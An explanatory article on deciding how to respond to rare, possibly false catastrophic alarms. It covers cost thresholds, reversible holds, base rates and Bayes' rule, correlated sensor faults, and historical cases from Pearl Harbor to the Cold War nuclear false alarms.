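# Designing AI to choose reversible delay when a rare, catastrophic alarm may be false

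## Rare alarms, irreversible responses and the option to wait

Some warning systems are meant to detect events that almost never happen but are ruinous when they do. Early-warning satellites detect missile launches, and banks' fraud filters try to catch the one transfer that will empty an account. These systems make mistakes, so whoever receives an alarm, whether a person or a program, has to choose a response without knowing if the danger is real. Some responses, such as launching a missile, cannot be undone.

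Besides believing an alarm or ignoring it, one can often take a reversible step and use the time to find out more. This is sometimes clearly the best choice, but it can also use up the only time available to prevent the harm.

### Two alarms

A watch officer in a missile-warning centre sees launches on the screen, apparently aimed at the officer's own country. The equipment is semi-automated, but human operators still interpret what it detects (Agahi, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, 2026). The officer can make two kinds of error, both defined in a 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces (Hayes, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, 2026). A "false report" is one that an operator released although the event did not happen or did not meet the criteria for release. A "mission failure" is a missile event that met the criteria but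 that the operator did not release. Designers can adjust how readily the system reports, but according to the instruction the potential for mistaken reports "can never be eliminated".

The other alarm was a bank's fraud alert, described in *DRN-4797599*, a 2024 decision by the UK Financial Ombudsman Service. A customer identified as Miss R was buying a house and tried to send £25,000 to a solicitor. Santander's fraud prevention systems flagged the payment and blocked it. When she rang the bank, she suggested sending the money again. The agent worried that both payments might then go through, and advised her to wait a few hours for the fraud team's checks. Santander released the original payment, and the solicitor received it later that day.

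Miss R complained, partly because she had told the bank about the house in advance. The ombudsman, Paul Cooper, sided with the bank. Cooper reasoned that letting customers clear a payment beforehand would make things easier for a thief who struck at about the same time. Cooper also imagined a case in which the same flag was correct, and Miss R was glad that the checks had stopped a thief from stealing £25,000 from her.

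A *false alarm* is an alarm with no real event behind it, like the one Miss R got. A *missed event* is a real event that gets no response, as would have happened in Cooper's imagined case if the bank had let the money go.

### When to act, if there are only two choices

Suppose for the moment that the only options are to act on the alarm or to dismiss it. Let *p* be the probability that the event is real, given everything known so far. Let *A* be the loss from acting on a false alarm, and *M* the loss from failing to act on a real event. Counting only the losses from error:

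| | Event is real (probability *p*) | Alarm is false (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | *A* |
| Dismiss | *M* | 0 |

Acting goes wrong only when the alarm is false, so its expected loss (the average over many such cases) is (1 − *p*)*A*. Dismissing goes wrong only when the event is real, so its expected loss is *pM*. Acting is better when

(1 − *p*)*A* < *pM*.

Add *pA* to both sides to get *A* < *p*(*A* + *M*), then divide:

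*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

The right-hand side is the *threshold*, the probability above which acting is the better choice. If the two errors are equally bad, *A* = *M* and the threshold is 0.5, so acting is better whenever the alarm is more likely to be true than false. If acting on a false alarm is 99 times as bad as missing a real event, *A* = 99*M* and the threshold is 0.99, so an alarm that is 95% likely to be true does not justify acting. If missing a real event is 99 times as bad as acting on a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01.

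*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the rule for machine learning and shows that it may be right to refuse a large card payment even when it is probably legitimate. In Elkan's illustrative figures, annoying a wrongly refused customer costs the bank $20, approving a good payment earns it 2% of the payment, and refusing a thief brings side benefits worth $20. Wrongly refusing a $1,000 payment therefore costs $40, and wrongly approving one costs $1,020, so the bank should refuse once the chance of fraud passes 40/1,060, or about 4%. For a $50 payment, the threshold is about 23%.

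The sum is correct only if *A* and *M* are differences between the two actions, measured from one baseline. Elkan found a published loan dataset that broke this rule. It listed two different costs for denying a loan, depending on whether the applicant would have repaid, although the bank's cash is the same either way. In a missile attack, *M* is only the damage that acting would have averted. It is easy to make a similar mistake and count all the damage from the attack, but a retaliatory launch does not stop warheads already in flight.

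One alarm can also have several thresholds, because each possible response has its own *A*. Under the instruction that Hayes analysed, warning of short-range missiles in a theatre of war goes out as fast as possible, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports", mainly so that forces can protect themselves. If the report is false, the operators cancel it, and some people have taken cover unnecessarily. But strategic warning informs decisions about nuclear weapons, and there the instruction allows "little room for error".

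The threshold is easy to calculate, but a model that can estimate a probability will not necessarily use it to decide. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small language models cases from 20 datasets and asked first for the probability of an event, then for a decision under stated costs. In one case, supporting a struggling student needlessly costs 100 and failing to step in before the student drops out costs 1,000, so the model should offer support when the probability of dropout is above about 0.09. Before further training, the models often chose actions that contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. They also changed their probabilities when they were given the costs, though the evidence was the same. Training on worked decisions helped substantially. The researchers also tested cases with one or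 both costs withheld, where no threshold can be calculated and the correct answer was to name what was missing and make no decision. Many real alarms have the same problem, since nobody has a good figure for *A* or *M* when the event is a war.

### A third choice

Medicine has a three-way version of the rule. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) considered a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat at once, or run a test first, and derived two thresholds where the simple rule has one. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test first between them. The size of the range where testing is best depends on the test's reliability and risks, and on the treatment's benefits and harms. A dangerous or uninformative test can eliminate that range.

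A *holding action*, or hold, is a step that the decision-maker can undo and that keeps later responses possible while evidence arrives. The doctor's test and Santander's block on Miss R's payment are both holds. An *irreversible action* is a step whose main effects nobody can undo without unacceptable losses.

Either acting on an alarm or dismissing it can be the irreversible step. A government with missiles on its screens risks believing a false alarm and firing back. A bank's main risk is dismissing a real alarm and letting the payment through, because money that has gone to a thief is hard to recover. A pause protects the government against a false alarm and the bank's customer against a missed event, so holding can't be equated with doing nothing. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, describes a similar split in environmental policy between "wait and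 learn" and "act, then learn". People who fear permanent damage from climate change favour acting early, because doing nothing while research continues may close off options that a precaution would have kept open.

Holds can harm people, often those who had no part in the decision. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million accounts because a faulty automated filter flagged deposits as potentially fraudulent. Customers lost access to all their money at the bank for at least two weeks on average, even though the bank could have taken other steps that would not have harmed them.

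A hold can also be wrong. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make a self-driving test car brake violently, so they built in a one-second pause before emergency braking. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), that pause began 1.2 seconds before the car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. During the pause, the software was meant to verify the hazard or the human operator was meant to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. At that point, the braking the engineers allowed could no longer have prevented the collision. It could still have reduced the speed of the impact, but the pause left only 0.2 seconds for braking.

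Reversibility comes in degrees, and it depends on whom an action affects, the period considered and what undoing it would take. Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way. Someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis can never work that afternoon instead. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest cleared for farming. A secondary forest may grow back and look much like the old one but have a different ecology. Holds may also be only partly reversible. Wells Fargo could lift a freeze, but a customer who had missed a rent payment in the meantime might have found that harder to undo.

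### What decides whether to hold

Whether a hold is better than acting on the alarm or dismissing it depends on how likely the alarm is to be true, how reliable that estimate is, and what anyone can learn before it is too late.

Waiting is more useful when the likelihood *p* is close to the threshold, because one more sensor reading can settle the decision. If *p* is far to one side, hardly any reading that might arrive in the next few minutes would change the decision, so a hold has little value.

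The rule depends on the true *p*, but the decision-maker has only an estimate of it. A model is *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. At high thresholds, small calibration errors can greatly increase the expected loss. Take *A* = 99*M* again, and suppose a model gives a probability of 0.995. This is above the threshold of 0.99, so under the rule the decision-maker should act. If the model is right only 95% of the time when it gives that probability, the expected loss is 0.05 × 99*M*, or 4.95*M*, from acting and 0.95*M* from dismissing the alarm. An error of 4.5 percentage points therefore leads to a choice with about five times the expected loss of the alternative.

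Checking calibration requires a record of similar cases, and for catastrophes there may be almost none. A real nuclear crisis would very likely be an *out-of-distribution input*, meaning one unlike those the model was built on. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, observes that little data from nuclear crises exists and that peacetime data differ from crisis data, so a system trained on other material is more likely to miss or misread signals. Because either error is possible, distrust of the estimate is not evidence that the alarm is false. Distrust does weaken the case for any permanent step, in either direction, that depends on the estimate, but it affects the case for a hold less because a hold depends less on the estimate.

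Economists call the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible decision *quasi-option value*, an idea that the OECD chapter traces to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. According to the chapter, there is nothing to gain by delay if nothing can resolve the ignorance. If the danger is real, damage may also mount during the delay. In the models of *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026), the decision-maker's moves while the choice is still open affect both the information available and the eventual cost of carrying out the choice.

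Ruzbahani (2026), in *Gather or Act?*, measured how often gathering evidence before acting was the best choice in a simulated chemical plant. The readings from one group of sensors stop changing because either a network link has failed, which takes about 40 minutes to repair, or an input module has frozen, which takes about an hour to replace. The plant behaves identically in both cases, and the wrong repair leaves it running on stale measurements while it drifts toward an emergency shutdown. Tracing the link takes two minutes and would show which fault it is. Ruzbahani simulated the available actions from each decision point under both possible causes, and weighted the results by how probable each cause was given the evidence so far. Gathering evidence first was best in 15.5% of the ambiguous decisions. The figure was 23.0% in a set weighted toward high-stakes cases, and 33.1% among those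 with no backup channel to switch to.

So even when a cheap and decisive check was available, going straight to another action was usually better. Those other actions included waiting, so the percentages measure active checking, not delay as such. The figures come from one simulated plant with accidental faults and shouldn't be applied to missiles or bank transfers. Another result probably does apply more widely. When Ruzbahani scored the actions with the true cause known, gathering evidence came out best in only 1.1 to 1.3% of all decisions, because a check can then do little except add delay and expense. Scoring by what the operator could have known at the time changed the answer on whether to gather evidence or act in 15% of the ambiguous cases, and in 22% of those in the high-stakes set. Anyone who reviews a hold after learning how the alarm turned out can easily make the same mistake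 of judging it by information the operator didn't have.

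## How base rates change what an alarm means

The chance *p* that an alarm is true depends on both how good the detector is and the *base rate*, which is how often the event occurs among all the cases the system examines, whether or not they set off an alarm. When the event is very rare, even an excellent detector can produce mostly false alarms, because it has far more chances to raise a false alarm than a true one.

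### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a probability, is easiest to use in this form:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio.

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the alarm is if the event is real than if it is not. The *prior* is the probability of the event before the alarm.

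Suppose a country has a 1% chance of coming under missile attack each year, an attack is sure to raise an alarm, and the system also raises 78 false alarms a year. Seventy-eight is a realistic number. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports in its appendix that US officers held between 43 and 255 "missile display conferences", the lowest level of conference on a possible attack, each year from 1977 to 1983.

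A year has 525,600 minutes, so at one attack per century, the odds that an attack begins in a given minute are about 1 to 52.6 million. The chance of a false alarm in the same minute is 78 in 525,600, or about 1 in 6,740. A real attack is certain to raise the alarm, so the likelihood ratio is about 6,740. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of about 1 to 7,800 that an alarm is real. The length of the interval cancels out, so using a minute doesn't affect the result. Over a century, the system would raise about 7,800 false alarms and one true one.

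Whether 1 in 7,800 is enough to act on depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Standley, Nuño and Sharpe combine those harms with Bayes' rule in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*. Their test is to act if the likelihood ratio exceeds *A*/*M* divided by the prior odds, where *A* is the harm from acting on a false alarm and *M* is the harm from missing a real attack. In this example, one alarm passes the test only if missing a real attack is more than 7,800 times as bad as acting on a false alarm. Waking a general might meet that condition, but firing missiles would not.

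Intrusion detection systems, which search computers' activity logs for signs of a break-in, have the same problem. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes a hypothetical small site whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in about ten records each, so about 2 records in every 100,000 belong to an intrusion. If the detector flags all of those records and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are true. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are true.

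Missing some intrusions makes alarms less believable, but much less so than raising false alarms does. At the lower false alarm rate, 58% of alarms are still true even if the detector catches only 70% of intrusions. The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, and the detection rate can't go above 100%, so once a detector catches most intrusions, only cutting false alarms can make its alarms much more believable. Axelsson's site was hypothetical, and there were no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, but the argument depends only on intrusions being rare. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all.

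### Sensors that share a fault

Suppose a radar checks every satellite alarm. It always detects a real attack, and it wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000. Its confirmation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which raises the odds of a real attack from 1:7,800 to 1:7.8. Even with both sensors reporting an attack, the probability of a real one is only about 11%. Confirmation from a third sensor of the same quality would raise it to 99%.

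Multiplying likelihood ratios this way is correct only if the sensors' errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from another more likely. Militaries try to achieve this with *dual phenomenology*, which requires agreement between two types of sensor that rely on different physics, such as infrared and radar. But the sensors can still raise a false alarm together if their data passes through the same faulty computer or if they both correctly detect a harmless rocket.

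The table shows the effect of a shared fault, assuming that a fraction of the satellite's false alarms have a cause that also produces false alarms in every other sensor, and that errors are otherwise independent.

| Share of false alarms that fool every sensor | Probability of attack if two sensors agree | If three agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
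| 1 in 10 | 0.13% | 0.13% |

If a fault shared by all the sensors causes a fraction *c* of false alarms, any number of additional sensors can multiply the odds that the alarm is real by at most 1/*c*. When the shared fault causes one false alarm in 100, a third sensor is almost worthless, and the money would be better spent on finding the fault.

Nobody knows these error rates exactly. In *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1995) applied Bayes' rule to the signals that US nuclear commanders receive from radars and satellites. They defined probability as a degree of belief and noted that the figures may be "fuzzy" because the evidence behind them may be thin. They also asked how to treat uncertainty about the probabilities themselves when the stakes include an accidental nuclear attack.

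Suppose there is a 90% chance that the radar is as good as described, and a 10% chance that it is defective and wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten. Averaging the error rates first and then applying Bayes' rule gives a probability of attack of about 1.2%. An easy mistake is to calculate the probability of attack for each kind of radar, 11% and 0.13%, and take the weighted average, which is about 10%. This ignores that the confirmation is itself evidence that the radar is defective, since a defective radar confirms false alarms a hundred times as often as a good one.

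In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) built the effect of base rates into a model for intelligence analysts. After each report, the analyst revises their estimates of both the source's credibility and the probability of attack. The model treats sources that depend on each other as one source.

### A prior for something that has never happened

The 1% a year was an assumption. No country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so nobody can find the base rate by counting attacks. There are several other ways to estimate it, but they give quite different answers.

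Doctors use the *rule of three* to estimate how high the risk of a complication they have not yet seen could be. If an event has not happened in *n* trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons when *n* is above 30. If the event has probability *q* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without it is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or roughly *e*<sup>−*nq*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *nq* is about 3. For 80 years without a nuclear missile attack, the rule gives an upper limit of 3.75% a year, though the true rate could be far lower.

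*Laplace's rule* gives an estimate instead of a ceiling. It starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the *n* trials. The resulting average is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 1.2% for 80 years. With little data, the result depends mostly on the starting assumption. Barrett and colleagues needed the probability that a leader would launch missiles in response to a serious but mistaken warning. For calm periods, they had one relevant case. Russia's leaders detected a Norwegian scientific rocket in 1995 and did not launch, which gives an average of one in three. For crises, they had no cases, so the average is one in two.

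Other starting assumptions are equally defensible. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice, gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1, and halves the estimate to about 0.6%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to express ignorance can produce conflicting results, and recommends using whatever real information is available.

One way to estimate a base rate is to use a *comparison class*, a set of similar events that have happened. Standley and colleagues used wars between states since 1816. They estimated a 31% chance of such a war starting in a given year, then multiplied it by the share of participating states that were defenders (62%) and the share of wars that involved countries now in NATO (46%). This gave an 8.8% yearly chance of an attack on NATO. But that figure covers any attack that leads to a war, and many of the wars predate nuclear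 weapons. A nuclear attack must be rarer, though these data can't be used to estimate how much rarer.

Using each figure in the earlier example, with 78 false alarms a year and a fully independent second sensor, gives:

| Source of the prior | Chance of attack per year | After one alarm | After two sensors agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | 0.6% | 1 in 12,600 | 7% |
| Laplace's rule | 1.2% | 1 in 6,400 | 14% |
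| Rule of three (ceiling) | 3.75% | 1 in 2,100 | 32% |
| Past wars | 8.8% | 1 in 890 | 53% |

The choice of prior hardly matters for an irreversible decision after one alarm, because the resulting probabilities of an attack are all tiny, but after two alarms it can determine whether an attack is more likely than not.

Someone might use the rule of three's upper limit as a cautious prior. In a missile-warning system, a high prior guards against missing an attack, but it also makes every false alarm more believable and a mistaken launch more likely. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns more generally that such limits can backfire in later decisions, and advises that it is "better to be candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such limits.

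It may also be possible to estimate the risk from events that precede the catastrophe and are common enough to count. Paté-Cornell's *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* describes a study of the heat-shield tiles on NASA's space shuttle. The study used a few poorly bonded tiles found by maintenance crews to estimate the risk of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. NASA thought this was too high. Its contractor instead counted tiles lost in flight, found only one in 68 flights, and lowered the estimate to 1 in 3,000. But lost tiles were too rare to give a stable estimate, and when two more came off, it went back to about 1 in 1,000.

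### When a low prior misleads

In a crisis, the prior should reflect the current risk of attack, not the yearly average. If leaders have good reason to think there is a 10% chance of attack this week, and the system raises its usual 1.5 false alarms a week, then the probability of attack after one alarm is about 6%. If an independent second sensor agrees, the probability rises to over 98%, compared with 11% for the same two sensors in peacetime. An officer who dismissed both sensors in a crisis because such alarms are nearly always false would probably be ignoring a real attack.

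One alarm is still weak evidence. Even if an attack were certain to come at some point that week, a given alarm would have only a 40% chance of being the real one, because the system would also raise 1.5 false alarms on average. Cold War procedures did not reflect this. Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear command expert Bruce Blair, who said that NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two justified a "high-confidence" assessment. In a tense period, when intelligence already suggested an attack, one false alarm from satellites or radars was therefore enough. NORAD would also have treated an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack. Under Bayes' rule, intelligence about an enemy's intentions can be used to set the prior, but it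 should not be given the same weight as a detection of missiles.

An attacker can also exploit a low prior by attacking when the defender thinks an attack is unlikely, whereas sensor faults do not depend on what the defender expects. Axelsson mentions old advice among security specialists that an intruder should try to get past an alarm during a building's normal operation, when the guards are used to false alarms.

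Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 is the classic case. Navy Secretary Frank Knox investigated soon afterwards, and his *Report by the Secretary of the Navy to the President* found that the army and navy commanders in Hawaii did not expect an attack while negotiations continued in Washington. They thought any surprise attack would come in the Far East. The army commander, General Short, was more worried about sabotage, so he had the planes parked close together, which made them easier to guard but also easier to bomb. The foreword to Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor*, a history of the intelligence failure, attributes it more to "a poverty of expectations" than to a lack of skill in reading signals.

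There were true alarms that morning. At 7:02, two privates at the Opana radar station on Oahu detected aircraft 137 miles to the north, according to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*. The National Park Service's *Remembering Pearl Harbor* describes the signal as larger than anything they had seen. They telephoned the information centre, where the only officer was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, on his second shift there.

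Tyler had reasons to expect friendly planes. According to the National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler*, a friend had told him that a local radio station played music without interruption when bombers were flying in from the mainland, and he had heard such music on his drive to work. The planes' course was also close to a direct line from San Francisco. He told the operators not to worry about it. The attack began about half an hour later.

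The planes' course was weak evidence, since it fitted Tyler's theory but did not rule out an attack. The size of the signal was better evidence, because a dozen bombers should not have produced the largest one the operators had ever seen. Tyler may not have understood how unusual it was. In the *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*, given to the Roberts Commission soon after the attack, he recalled hearing of "a large number of aircraft" and admitted that he had very little idea of his duties. Later inquiries cleared him of negligence. Although the low prior was a good reason not to sound a general alarm, he could still have telephoned a superior, which is worth doing even when an attack is very unlikely.

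Shortly after seven, a destroyer at the harbour entrance had also reported attacking a submarine. Admiral Bloch considered that this might be the start of an attack, but dismissed the idea because there had been many recent reports of submarine contacts. Either report might have seemed weak by itself, but together they were much stronger evidence of an attack, because the likelihood ratios of independent reports multiply under Bayes' rule. A submarine at the harbour mouth makes a large formation of unidentified planes far more worrying. But the radar report never reached the army or navy commander. Knox believed that, properly handled, it would have given enough warning to prevent most of the damage.

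Blum and Paté-Cornell used their model to estimate what an analyst could have inferred in the ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The model divides the Pacific into triangles and estimates the Japanese carriers' location every 12 hours. From documents of the time, they judged that American planners would have given Oahu a 6.2% chance of being the carriers' next target. News of a diplomatic breakdown and new Japanese task forces raises that to 9.5%, compared with 85.5% for Manila Bay. From 27 November, US listening stations picked up no signals from the carriers, and naval intelligence concluded that they were still in home waters. In the model, a fleet crossing the open ocean is just as likely to be silent as one in home waters, so each silent half-day makes an attack on Oahu slightly more likely.

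On 6 December, Blum and Paté-Cornell's model still put the probability of an attack on Oahu within a week at only 2.5%. Yet it had already recommended an alert on 2 December, when the probability was too small to show on their graph. They had assumed that an attack on Oahu without timely warning would be 100,000 times as bad as an alert, which makes an alert worthwhile at a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

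The recommendation depends heavily on that ratio, and the researchers found no record of how commanders at the time had weighed the consequences. The model also assumes that an attack will eventually come, so an alert can be premature but never false. It also provides no way to detect that its priors are wrong. Manila Bay's prior probability was so much higher than Oahu's that it would have taken much more than ten days of radio silence for Oahu to become the more probable target.

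In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) argues from Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War that military planners should not count on unambiguous warning, because the search for certainty can be disastrous. At Pearl Harbor, though, commanders could have acted on ambiguous warning by spreading out the planes, manning the guns or sending the fleet to sea. If no attack had come, they would have lost some training time and the ships could have returned to port. Launching missiles has a far larger *A*, so the same evidence would not come close to justifying it.

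## What happened in past false attack warnings and mistaken identifications

In the first week of June 1980, a faulty computer twice showed Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the warning system and, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), counted the alarms of the previous eighteen months and recorded how far up the chain of command they went.

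### How alarms moved up the American system

Four command posts received warning data. NORAD analysed it inside a mountain in Colorado, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The other two were the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon and its backup. When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts held a conference call at one of three levels.

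| Conference | Who took part | 1979 | First half of 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 | 0 |

There was one threat assessment conference for every 37 display conferences about a possible threat, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference. The responses were more disruptive at each level. A display conference took up some officers' time, but a threat assessment conference could lead to orders to help forces survive an attack, such as preparing aircraft for takeoff.

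*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, lists a fifth threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980. This is probably a mistake, because a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers dealt with the alarm without escalating it to that level.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences were about real objects. In October 1979, a radar picked up a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit, and the system reported a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, got a call at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he found it "chilling", and it made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes left.

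In March 1980, Soviet forces launched missiles from the Kuril Islands for training, and the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when the missiles turned out to have landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) had already changed its readiness, and the president's emergency command plane had begun to roll.

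The missiles in March were real, so a second type of sensor would have detected them too and would not have exposed the error. The officers had to wait to see where the missiles were going. In the other two cases there were no missiles, and checking the sensors was enough to expose the error.

### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memo to President Carter, which explained that a simulated attack meant for testing had got into the live warning system. The system had then automatically sent it to the other command posts.

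According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was using simulation software to test its computers when the simulation somehow crossed into the regular display. It describes newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape as a distortion. Engineers could not reproduce the failure, and four months later NORAD's commander still did not know whether to blame a person, a computer or both. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was turned down for lack of funds. It got a separate test facility after the false alarms.

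Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies in less than a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data that did not pass through NORAD's computers, so they could compare it with the output of those computers. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

Other sources give eight minutes but disagree about what NORAD concluded at the end of them. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that it concluded there was no attack. The second version fits the other evidence much better, since nobody called a missile attack conference, and the headline may have left out the word "no".

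In the meantime, ten fighters took off to defend against an attack, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. But Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Kimball (2019) also writes that the bomber and missile forces were on full alert. Brown had access to the officers involved and wrote within two weeks, so his account probably deserves more weight, although he had an obvious reason to reassure the president.

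### June 1980: engines on, engines off

The next fault was in a device at NORAD that put warning data into messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages constantly to check that the lines were working, using the same format as for a real attack but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and showed nothing wrong, and its officers could not see what they were sending to the other command posts.

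The fault first appeared on 28 May, for six seconds, and led only to a technical investigation. On 3 June it lasted half an hour. The times below come from Brown's memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and some of the other details come from Hart and Goldwater.

| Time since first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two missiles launched from submarines, and soon afterwards 200. NORAD tells SAC by telephone that it has no sign of a launch. |
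| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen then clears, and the crews shut down the engines but stay on board. |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles. |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles. The duty officer calls a missile display conference and later upgrades it to a threat assessment conference. |
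| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends. |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert, and the crews return to barracks. |

All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts saw different numbers. At one point, the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

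The duty officer upgraded the call to a threat assessment conference partly to end the incident, by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But Pacific Command automatically launched its airborne command post whenever a threat assessment conference was called. The plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed up for several hours.

On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings came back. A software fix meant to recognise the error failed to stop them. SAC's crews started their engines again, and this time the alert ended after 17 minutes.

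Before these alarms, SAC's duty officer had to alert the crews on any indication of an attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer had to compare NORAD's data with SAC's direct sensor data. In a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, Budura (1980) described the new rule more strictly, saying that SAC would not change its posture until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or direct sensor data arrived.

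Starting the engines did little harm, and Hart and Goldwater thought SAC had been right to do it, because bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape. Whether it was sensible to demand more evidence first depends on how long it takes to compare the warning with other data. SAC had a direct feed from the satellites and from the radars that watched for missiles from submarines, so its officer could check those in seconds. Data from the other radars reached SAC only through NORAD, and waiting for it might have taken minutes that the bombers did not have.

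The senators also noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the data were false, and worried that the same people might not have recognised a real attack that began during that confusion. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

### Two alarms in Moscow

The Soviet Union's early-warning satellites were still new when they raised a false alarm on 26 September 1983, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* notes. Shortly after midnight, computers at a bunker near Moscow reported one missile launched from the United States, and then four more. A rare alignment of a satellite, the sun and high clouds caused the false alarm, because the clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor.

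The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false. Accounts differ on whether he reported a malfunction to his superiors or told them nothing, but he did not report an attack. He waited, and after several minutes the ground radars had still found nothing.

The absence of radar detections was weak evidence of a false alarm, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The radars could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, so they would have shown nothing during the first part of the flight even if the attack had been real. The American officers in 1979 and 1980 were in a much better position to judge, since their satellites should have detected a real launch almost at once.

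Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because he believed a real American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, since a handful would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also distrusted the new satellites. Both were good reasons, but the first holds only if the attacker would launch a large strike.

On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar in the far north detected a single rocket rising off Norway. It resembled an American Trident missile launched from a submarine. Seeing only one rocket did not reassure Russian officers, because they feared that one warhead exploding at high altitude might blind Russia's radars before the main attack. When the rocket's stages separated, they looked like several warheads.

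The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights. The scientists had notified Russia in advance, but the foreign ministry did not pass the message on to the military. President Yeltsin received the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch, and submarine commanders were told to prepare to retaliate. After eight of the ten minutes allowed for a decision, tracking showed that the rocket was heading out to sea.

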